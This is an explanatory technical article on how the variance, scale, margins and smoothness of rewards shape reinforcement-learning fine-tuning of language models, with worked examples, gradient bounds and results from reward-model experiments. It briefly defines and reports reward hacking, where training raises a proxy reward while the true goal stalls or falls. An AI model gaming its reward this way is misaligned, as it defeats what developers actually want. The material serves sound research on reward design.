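# How the variance, scale, margins and smoothness of rewards shape what a fine-tuned language model learns

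## How a reward score becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its outputs with a number called a reward, then updating the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers apply them to large language models after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A pretrained model can already write fluently, and reinforcement learning changes which of its possible outputs it is likely to produce.

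A language model defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and in this setting researchers call the model a *policy*. In each round of training, the policy samples one or more outputs for a prompt, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A scoring function gives each finished output a number. An update to the parameters then makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A training run often lasts thousands or millions of batches (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

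The score usually comes once, at the end of the output, and doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. For this reason, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole output as a single action, and the mathematics below does the same.

### Where the scores come from

One source is a *reward model*. People, or another language model, read two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and fit that number to the recorded choices. The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

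P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula assumes that every item has a positive strength p, and that a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r gives the version above. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the chosen output's score above the rejected one's.

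Lambert points out that the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. It can even differ from prompt to prompt without raising the loss, because each comparison pairs outputs for the same prompt.

The other source is a *verifiable reward*, a score from an automatic check. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule for mathematics, which scores an answer 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs unit tests. Many training recipes use both sources. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on checkable reasoning problems, then mixed those with reward models for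 general preferences in the last stage.

Either kind of score is normally a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *ground truth reward* that would capture exactly what the developer wants. This is obvious for a reward model, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that it also holds for most automatic checks, because a mathematics checker usually ignores the intermediate steps and can misread the answer, and no set of unit tests covers everything. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the proxy reward while the ground truth reward stays the same or falls.

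### The objective and its gradient

The quantity that training tries to maximize is the expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the starting point:

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an output sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy made before reinforcement learning began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

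Ahmadian and colleagues subtract this *KL penalty* from the reward, so the score for an output y is r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). An output that has become twice as probable as under the reference model therefore has its score reduced by 0.69λ. The penalty is zero at the first step because the two models are identical. According to Lambert, many developers now omit the penalty when they use verifiable rewards, and the rest of this derivation omits it too.

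The expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs, Σ π(y) r(y). The parameters affect it only through the probabilities π(y). The scoring function can therefore be a black box, such as a test suite, since the calculation never differentiates it. Calculus supplies the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase in the parameters. Substituting it turns the gradient of the sum back into an average that sampling can estimate:

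∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π]

The factor ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes output y more probable, and the reward says how far to go in that direction.

Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves this average unchanged. The extra term is b times the sum of ∇π(y) over all outputs, and because probabilities always sum to 1, that sum is zero. The general form of the *policy gradient* is then

E[(r − b) ∇log π]

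The number b is the *baseline*, and r − b is the *advantage*. A positive advantage raises an output's probability and a negative one lowers it. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but shifting it doesn't change the advantage if the baseline shifts by the same amount.

### Three outputs worked by hand

The gradient is simple if the policy has one adjustable number, a *logit*, for every possible output. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a tabular policy. The softmax function converts the logits θ into probabilities: π(y) = e^θ(y) / Σ e^θ(z), where the sum is over all outputs z.

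Nudging θ(y) upward raises log π(y) at the rate 1 − π(y), and lowers the log-probability of every other output at the rate π(y). Weighting these rates by reward and by probability gives the gradient for the logit of y:

π(y) r(y) (1 − π(y)) − π(y) Σ π(z) r(z), summed over the other outputs z

Collecting terms leaves

π(y) (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's mean reward on the prompt. The mean appears here without anyone having chosen a baseline.

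Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A has probability 0.5 and reward 1, B has probability 0.3 and reward 0, and C has probability 0.2 and reward 0. The mean reward V is 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A's logit, 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 for B's and 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10 for C's. These gradients always sum to zero. One step with a learning rate of 1 (the multiplier on the gradient) moves the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17.

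B and C earned the same score, but B's logit fell more because B was more probable. Low probability also slows the discovery of good outputs. If C were the correct answer instead of A, the mean reward would be 0.2 and C's logit would rise by only 0.16. Shang and colleagues prove that, over a fixed stretch of training, wrong scores on outputs that start out improbable enough have a negligible effect, even when the gradient is exact.

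No one can compute an exact gradient for a real language model, which has far too many possible outputs. Training estimates it from samples, and a single sample can point somewhere quite different from the average. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the formula: if the policy draws an output with probability P, its logit moves by the learning rate times (1 − P) times the advantage, and every other logit moves the opposite way in proportion to its own probability. With a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, the three possible draws in the example produce these changes:

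| Output drawn | Chance of the draw | Change to A's logit | Change to B's logit | Change to C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.25 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.25 | +0.15 | −0.40 |

Drawing B raises the logit of C, even though C is also a wrong answer. Averaged over the three draws, the changes are again 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10.

*Gradient noise* is the variance of the sampled estimate around that average. In the example, it totals 0.060 across the three logits. The choice of baseline matters because it affects this noise. With a baseline of zero, drawing A would change the logits by +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20, and drawing B or C would change nothing. The average would be the same, but the noise would rise to 0.095.

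*Reward variance* is the variance of the scores themselves, E[(r − V)²], over outputs that the current policy samples for one prompt. In the example it is 0.25 under either baseline. Razin and colleagues warn against confusing it with gradient noise. Taking more samples per prompt reduces gradient noise but does not change reward variance. Gradient noise hinders training, whereas some reward variance is necessary, because low reward variance caps the size of the gradient. If all three outputs scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

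### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Three algorithms recur throughout this literature, and they differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, usually another copy of the language model, to predict the reward still to come from each point in an output. A token's advantage is roughly the reward that followed minus that prediction.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs from each output's reward, so it needs no second network. Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to preference training for language models.

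GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares the outputs in a *group*, the set sampled for one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

For a group of four outputs with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the successful output an advantage of 1 and each of the others −0.33. GRPO gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Both methods then apply an output's advantage to every token in it. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability but does not change the reward.

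### Why the ranking of outputs does not settle the update

The variance, scale, margins and smoothness of a reward can each change what the policy learns. *Scale* is the overall size of the scores, which changes when every score is multiplied by the same constant. A *margin* is the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. *Smoothness* is how gradually the score changes between similar outputs.

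The variance, scale and margins of rewards are related. Razin and colleagues show that reward variance equals half the average squared margin between two outputs drawn independently from the policy. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies every margin by c and the variance by c².

The usual test of a reward model is *accuracy*, or how often the model puts two outputs in the right order. Accuracy measures none of these properties. In the next table, A, B and C keep the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but have three different sets of rewards. All three sets rank A above B and B above C.

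| Rewards for A, B, C | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0 | +0.235 | −0.129 | −0.106 | 0.222 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | +0.115 | +0.039 | −0.154 | 0.150 |
| 0.1, 0.01, 0 | +0.0235 | −0.0129 | −0.0106 | 0.002 |

The first two rows differ only in B's score, which is close to C's in the first and close to A's in the second. After one step with a learning rate of 1, B's probability falls from 0.30 to about 0.25 under the first set of rewards. Under the second, it barely changes, and almost all of A's gain comes from C. The third row uses the first row's rewards at a tenth of the scale, so its update has the same direction but is a tenth of the size. A learning rate ten times larger would make up that difference, as would dividing by the standard deviation, but no change in learning rate would make the first row's update match the second's,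 because B's relative score is different.

The effect also appears in real training runs. Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of a ground truth reward without changing any rankings. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out.

Smoothness needs a richer picture, because a policy with a separate logit for every output has no notion of two outputs being alike. In a real network all outputs share parameters, so pushing one up drags similar ones along. Shang and colleagues analyze an intermediate case in which each output has a vector of features φ(y), and the logit is the product of that vector with the shared parameters. The logit of y then changes at the rate

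Σ π(z) (r(z) − V) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum includes y itself, and the inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how alike the two outputs are.

In the next example, the rewards are the original 1, 0 and 0, but B is a near copy of A, perhaps the same derivation with one wrong sign. Every feature vector has length 1, the inner product of A and B is 0.9, and C is unrelated to both. B's logit now changes by −0.15 + 0.9 × 0.25 = +0.075. The wrong answer becomes more probable because it resembles the right one, and the increase in A's logit shrinks from 0.25 to 0.115. When near-identical outputs receive very different rewards, shared parameters make it harder for the model to learn to distinguish them. A deep network's features also change during training, so this linear model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

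## Measuring reward variance, and why low variance stalls training

Accuracy doesn't measure several properties of a reward, and reward variance is the easiest of these to check. Checking it requires samples from the policy and a score for each, but no training.

### How to measure it

The samples have to come from the policy that training will start with, at the temperature (how random the sampling is) that training will use. Outputs from a public benchmark can't replace them, because a reward model can separate those outputs well and still give nearly equal scores to everything this policy writes. For their 2025 experiments, Razin and colleagues drew 500 prompts from the training set and sampled 10 outputs for each.

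Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable, since one might run from −20 to 20 and the other from 0 to 1. Razin and colleagues therefore normalized each reward model's 5,000 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation must be calculated across all prompts, because dividing each prompt's scores by that prompt's own standard deviation would set every prompt's variance to 1 and erase the differences being measured.

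The estimate for a prompt with G sampled outputs is then

s² = Σ (r_i − r̄)² / (G − 1)

where r̄ is the mean of the G scores. The common scale makes the average of these numbers easy to read. The 5,000 scores now have a total variance of 1, which splits into the spread among outputs for the same prompt and the spread among the prompts' means. An average reward variance of 0.63 means that about 63% of the spread lies within prompts. The other 37% comes from some prompts scoring higher than others whatever the policy writes. The policy can't learn from that part, because it chooses outputs and not prompts.

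Averaging the reward standard deviation over prompts can also hide prompts with no variance, so the low percentiles matter more. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, used the 10th percentile and left out prompts whose mean reward already exceeded 0.9. Low variance does no harm on those prompts because the policy has already solved them and has little left to gain, but it is a warning sign when the mean reward is low.

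High variance is also hard to interpret without the mean reward. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), the standard deviation of rewards in each training batch fell from about 1.8 to 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as the models settled on correct answers. On the harder MATH dataset, it stayed high for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which the paper interprets as guessing. Batch standard deviation is a cruder measure than per-prompt variance because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between outputs.

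Small samples can give misleading estimates of reward variance. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail in 60% of cases, and the estimated variance will be zero although the true value is 0.0475. With 128 attempts, this happens about once in 700 cases. *Learning from Failures* (2026) used 128 samples per context, but with small policies that take almost no compute to sample from.

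Noise in the scorer is another source of error, because it adds to the measured variance without giving the policy anything to learn. For example, a language model acting as judge may score the same output differently on different occasions. Scoring the same outputs several times gives an estimate of this noise, which can then be subtracted. *p1* (2026) makes a similar correction in prompt optimization, where the policy writes a system prompt (standing instructions for a model) and the reward is the success rate of responses under that prompt. It subtracts the variance due to sampling the responses, which leaves the variance between system prompts. In separate runs on ten AIME 2024 mathematics competition problems, the gain in training reward rose roughly linearly with this remaining variance.

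### Why low variance means a small gradient

For a policy with one logit per output, the gradient for output y is π(y)A(y), where A(y) = r(y) − V is the advantage over the mean reward. The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore Σ π(y)²A(y)². No probability exceeds 1, so π(y)² is never larger than π(y), and

Σ π(y)² A(y)² ≤ Σ π(y) A(y)² = reward variance

The gradient can't be longer than the reward's standard deviation. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0, the gradient's length is about 0.31 and the reward's standard deviation is 0.5.

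If the rewards are instead 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50, A still ranks first and the others still tie, so the two reward functions score the same on any test of ranking. But the gradient is 100 times smaller, falling from 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10 to 0.0025, −0.0015 and −0.0010, and the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

Without a KL penalty, a higher learning rate can make up for rewards that shrink equally on every prompt. This is harder when rewards shrink on only some prompts. If they shrink 100-fold there, a learning rate large enough for those prompts would be 100 times too large for the rest.

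With a KL penalty, low reward variance limits the final result as well as slowing training. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 0.05, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 raise A's probability from 0.50 to almost 1, while rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 raise it only to 0.55, however long training continues. When the spread of the rewards is small compared with λ, the mean reward at this optimum is higher than at the start by about the variance divided by λ. *Learning from Failures* reports that its method's gain over supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, similarly tracked the reward variance divided by the method's coefficient λ.

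Reward variance puts an upper bound on the size of the gradient, but high variance does not guarantee a large gradient. Suppose a policy has 1,000 equally likely outputs, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0. The variance is 0.25, but the squared length of the gradient is only 0.00025, because each output has a probability of 0.001. *MMR1* (2025) states that the expected improvement from REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance, but this example shows that the constant of proportionality has to depend on the policy.

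With pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and drops to about 0.01 at success rates of 1% and 99%. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives that the gradient likewise shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, which motivates the prompt-selection methods discussed later.

### The bound for a real language model

A real model builds its output token by token from shared parameters, so the one-line proof no longer applies. For rewards between −1 and 1, Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that

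‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the gradient of the expected reward for one prompt. L is the number of tokens in an output. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs for that prompt. γ is the largest factor, over every partial output, by which the network can magnify a small change in parameters into a change in the next token's logits.

The proof separates outputs by how far their rewards lie from the mean. Those within a distance c have nearly equal rewards, so their effects nearly cancel, and together they contribute at most 2Lγc. Outputs further out can each have a large effect, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to STD²/c², so together they contribute at most 4Lγ · STD²/c². Setting c = STD^(2/3) and adding the two limits gives a total of at most 6Lγ · STD^(2/3).

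A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. The gradient is the average of (r − V)∇log π, the length of ∇log π never exceeds 2Lγ, and the average size of r − V never exceeds STD. The gradient's length is therefore at most 2Lγ · STD, which has the same form as the bound for one logit per output.

Both formulas are too loose to predict an actual gradient. With 512 tokens, γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the published bound still allows a gradient norm of about 143. The formulas are useful because they show that the gradient goes to zero as the standard deviation does, whatever the mean reward is. A policy whose outputs all earn 0.2 therefore gets zero gradient, as does one whose outputs all earn 0.95.

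PPO has the same problem. Its clipped objective has a slightly different gradient, and Razin and colleagues show that the difference is at most 12Lγ/δ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that sampled the batch. Here δ is the clipping range, and the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The two policies are identical when PPO starts on a batch, so the distance is then zero and the original bound applies.

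Adam, the standard optimizer, does not increase a flat prompt's share of the update. It can turn a small gradient into a normal-sized step, but it rescales the batch gradient, after the contributions of all the prompts have been added together. If one prompt contributes 0.3 to some parameter's gradient and a flat prompt contributes 0.003, Adam multiplies both by the same factor, so the flat prompt still supplies about 1% of the step.

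### Early experiments and the supervised warm-up

The 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by today's standards, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. Three datasets contained many prompts for which the reward had a near-zero standard deviation and a low mean: NarrativeQA (answering questions about stories), ToTTo (describing a table in a sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words). The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly everything they were likely to write scored equally badly.

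On NarrativeQA, PPO lowered the mean training reward slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10, while supervised fine-tuning on reference answers reached 0.49. On the IMDB film reviews, where few prompts had low reward variance, PPO reached 0.89 and supervised fine-tuning 0.88. Across the seven datasets, PPO did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning when the 10th percentile of the prompts' reward standard deviations was lower.

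Poor exploration could explain that pattern instead of a vanishing gradient, since PPO may never have sampled a good answer. Razin and colleagues tested this with classification tasks that had ten labels or fewer, so they could score every possible output and compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example. Then they gave one label a reward of 1 and every other label −1. For 10% of the examples, the rewarded label was one the network had learned not to produce, so almost all of its probability lay on outputs that earned −1.

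Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. Raising the reward for wrong labels from −1 to 0.5 did not end the stall, so a low mean reward was not the cause.

The gradient formulas explain the contrast. Suppose the correct output has probability π = 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while every other output earns 0. The policy gradient for the correct output's logit is π(1 − π), or about 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the same logit up with a gradient of size 1 − π, or 0.999. For a simple linear classifier trained with reinforcement learning, Razin and colleagues prove that the time to classify such an example correctly grows at least as fast as 1/STD², where STD is the standard deviation of the reward. With supervised fine-tuning, it grows no faster than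 the logarithm of 1/STD.

They also tried three common adjustments to PPO. The figures below are mean training rewards on NarrativeQA. An entropy bonus gives the model extra reward for keeping its output distribution spread out.

| Training method | Settings tried | Mean training reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default settings | – | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
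| Higher temperature | 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | – | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's contribution to the update, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute negligibly compared with the others. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus spreads probability onto new outputs, but seldom onto good ones, because a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs and nearly all of them are bad.

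The supervised warm-up works because it gets the policy to attempt the task, and some attempts then score better than others. The warm-up can be short. On NarrativeQA, a warm-up on 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual number of steps, let PPO reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full warm-up. The model was noticeably worse after the short warm-up than after the full one, but PPO then closed almost all of the gap.

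These results are now of little use for estimating how often the problem occurs, because the rewards mostly measured word overlap with a reference text, none came from human preferences, and a model already tuned to follow instructions would seldom ignore the task completely.

A narrower version of the same failure occurs in current models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B all stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence was concentrated on a few high values even when the answer was wrong. A reward for accurate confidence can have little effect on such a policy, because if one value has a probability of 1 − ε, the absolute gradients for all the confidence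 values add up to at most 2ε times the range of their expected rewards. In one training run with Qwen3-8B, the stated confidence became better calibrated on average but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

Wang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning as a remedy, training the model before reinforcement learning on responses whose stated confidence covered the whole scale. This reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual success with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. The 2023 paper had argued that near-certain output distributions were unlikely to matter for language models. That may be right for whole answers, but the distribution over a single number inside an answer can be nearly certain.

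### How an accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow

A bound on the gradient describes only one moment. The gradient could start out tiny and then grow quickly, in which case low variance at the start would cost little. Razin and colleagues ruled this out in 2025 by showing that low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small as well, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

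(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. A thousandfold cut in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The result covers the ground truth reward as well as the proxy, since neither can rise while the policy stays where it is. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Its constant also depends on the output length and on the largest value of γ during training, so a network whose γ grew sharply could in theory escape.

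A perfectly accurate reward model can still produce arbitrarily low reward variance, and this leads to a stronger theorem. For any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, yet training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the ground truth reward by a given amount. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but produces the same increase quickly.

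The slow reward model ranks the outputs correctly, but all its scores fall within an interval narrower than 1/T, which makes the training time at least proportional to T. The fast one gives a score of 1 to a single good output and scores near zero to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. If there are N possible outputs, its accuracy can be as low as 2/N. It still works because the policy moves towards the high-scoring output, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that output's initial probability.

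This theorem applies to a policy with one logit per output, exact gradients and a sufficiently weak KL penalty. It shows that such reward models exist, not that accurate reward models tend to make training slow in practice. The problem also doesn't carry over to best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N outputs and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking matters there, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The same reward model could therefore be ideal for choosing among finished outputs and nearly useless for training.

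### The Pythia experiment

The earlier example of a compressed ground truth reward comes from a larger experiment in which Razin and colleagues tested this theory. They fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth. This let them measure the ground truth reward exactly, but it is uncertain how far the results carry over to human preferences.

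The researchers trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The models differed in where the pairs came from. Some pairs were *on-policy*, meaning the starting policy wrote both outputs, and the rest used outputs already in UltraFeedback. The sixth reward, the compressed one, was ArmoRM's own scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The researchers then put all the rewards on a common scale with the procedure described above.

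| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Reward model, 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Reward model, 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Reward model, 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Reward model, no on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
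| ArmoRM, compressed on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training the reward model with on-policy pairs doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630. A reward model learns to separate the kinds of output it sees in training, and the policy itself wrote these outputs. But accuracy on UltraFeedback's own outputs fell, so a conventional benchmark would have ranked the reward model with the highest variance last.

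The size of this effect depends on how far the policy's outputs are from the preference data. In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was first fine-tuned on the preferred UltraFeedback outputs. The reward variance was then 0.746 with no on-policy pairs and 0.755 with only on-policy pairs.

Average reward variance can hide prompts with almost no variance. The compressed reward has a mean variance of 0.111, but its variance is about 0.22 on the untouched prompts and practically zero on the others.

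Training used RLOO with two outputs per prompt and ran for six epochs. It was slow with the compressed reward. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxy reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, even though ArmoRM was the measure of success.

High variance speeds up learning only over a short run. With longer training on a proxy, the ground truth reward levels off sooner and can fall because of reward hacking. The accurate rewards also reached a given level of ground truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

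After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.834 with the increase in ground truth reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs had a correlation of −0.507 with the ground truth increase. These correlations come from only six reward models. Among the five trained ones, accuracy on the policy's outputs rises with variance, so only the sixth, the compressed reward, separates the two effects.

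Part of the 0.982 is also simple arithmetic. On a common scale, a reward with more spread within prompts registers a bigger increase for the same change in the policy. The ground truth increase has no such built-in link, and there the correlation was much weaker in the other settings that Razin and colleagues tried:

| Setting | Variance and proxy increase | Variance and ground truth increase | Variance with accuracy, and ground truth increase |
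|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different reward scaling | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |

The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy, which predicted the ground truth increase better than variance alone in every setting. The figures in the bottom row are probably weak because the trained reward models there all had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference in their results.

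### Whether variance is just a learning rate

RLOO doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so a reward that varies more within prompts produces larger updates, as a higher learning rate would. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) raises this point about its own RLOO runs, which had applied the same normalization constants to different reward models. It repeats some of those runs with a separate scale for each reward model.

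The same doubt applies to the 2025 correlations. Razin and colleagues scaled each reward model separately to fix the total spread of its scores, but the spread within prompts could still differ. The row for different reward scaling in the table above partly answers this doubt. In that experiment, they divided each reward by the square root of its average variance, which gave all the rewards the same average spread within prompts. The correlation with the proxy increase barely changed. They also report that changing the learning rate had no noticeable effect on the trends, and that multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't alter the trends in preliminary tests.

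Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change how the variance is distributed over the prompts, so the compressed reward is still flat on half of them. It also scales the gradient noise as much as the gradient. On a flat prompt the sampled estimate may already be mostly noise, and scaling it up then gives a larger step in a poor direction. Razin and colleagues suggest that scaling might help more when combined with more samples per prompt, and they leave open how best to train a reward model for higher variance. GRPO, by contrast, rescales rewards separately for each prompt. The discussion of group normalization covers whether that fixes low variance.

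### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so no reward model has a single value for it. Suppose outputs A and B are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that often writes A and almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B and almost never A. Razin and colleagues prove that the gap in training time can be arbitrarily large, even when the two policies start with the same ground truth reward.

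They then trained several policies for two epochs with four public reward models. The table gives the increase in ground truth reward for three of these policies. Its second column shows each reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain for Pythia-1B | Gain for Llama-3.2-1B | Gain for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
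| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model came first for each policy, and the RewardBench leader came first only once. Some gaps are small. The top two results for Pythia-1B differ by no more than the variation between runs, and all four results for the larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fall between 0.091 and 0.099.

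RM-Gemma-2B shows most clearly why variance alone is a poor basis for choosing a reward model. It had the highest variance of the four reward models for every policy. With Llama-3.2-1B, its variance was 0.644, and training raised the score it assigned by 0.898, the largest increase of the four. But the ground truth reward rose by only 0.274, the smallest gain. RM-Gemma-2B's accuracy on that policy's outputs was 0.676, against 0.716 to 0.737 for the others, so more of what the policy learned was wrong. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much damage each error does, which varies widely, as a later section explains.

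All four reward models also had much lower variance with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at 0.26 to 0.34, than with the version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, at 0.50 to 0.64. Variance measured on one checkpoint may therefore be a poor predictor of variance on the next, and the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning. Repeating the measurement on a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps takes little compute, and it shows which prompts have lost their reward variance and whether their mean reward was high or low when that happened.

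## Reward model margins, and whether confidence flattens the gradient

A reward has low variance when the margins between the policy's own outputs are small. The size of a reward model's margin between two outputs depends on the preference data, the loss function and the length of training, as well as on how clearly one output is better than the other.

### How Bradley–Terry training widens margins

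If a reward model scores the chosen output m points above the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). Gradient descent therefore pushes the two scores apart in proportion to σ(−m), the probability the model assigns to the rejected output being preferred.

| Margin m | Confidence that the chosen output wins | Force widening the margin |
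|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The gradient shrinks quickly as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If the margin started at zero and grew at a rate equal to the gradient, it would satisfy m + e^m = 1 + t after training time t. It would reach 2.2 at about t = 10, 4.6 at t = 103 and 6.9 at t = 998. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the margin, even though the model has received no new evidence about which output is better. A confidence of 99% can therefore reflect long training as much as strong evidence.

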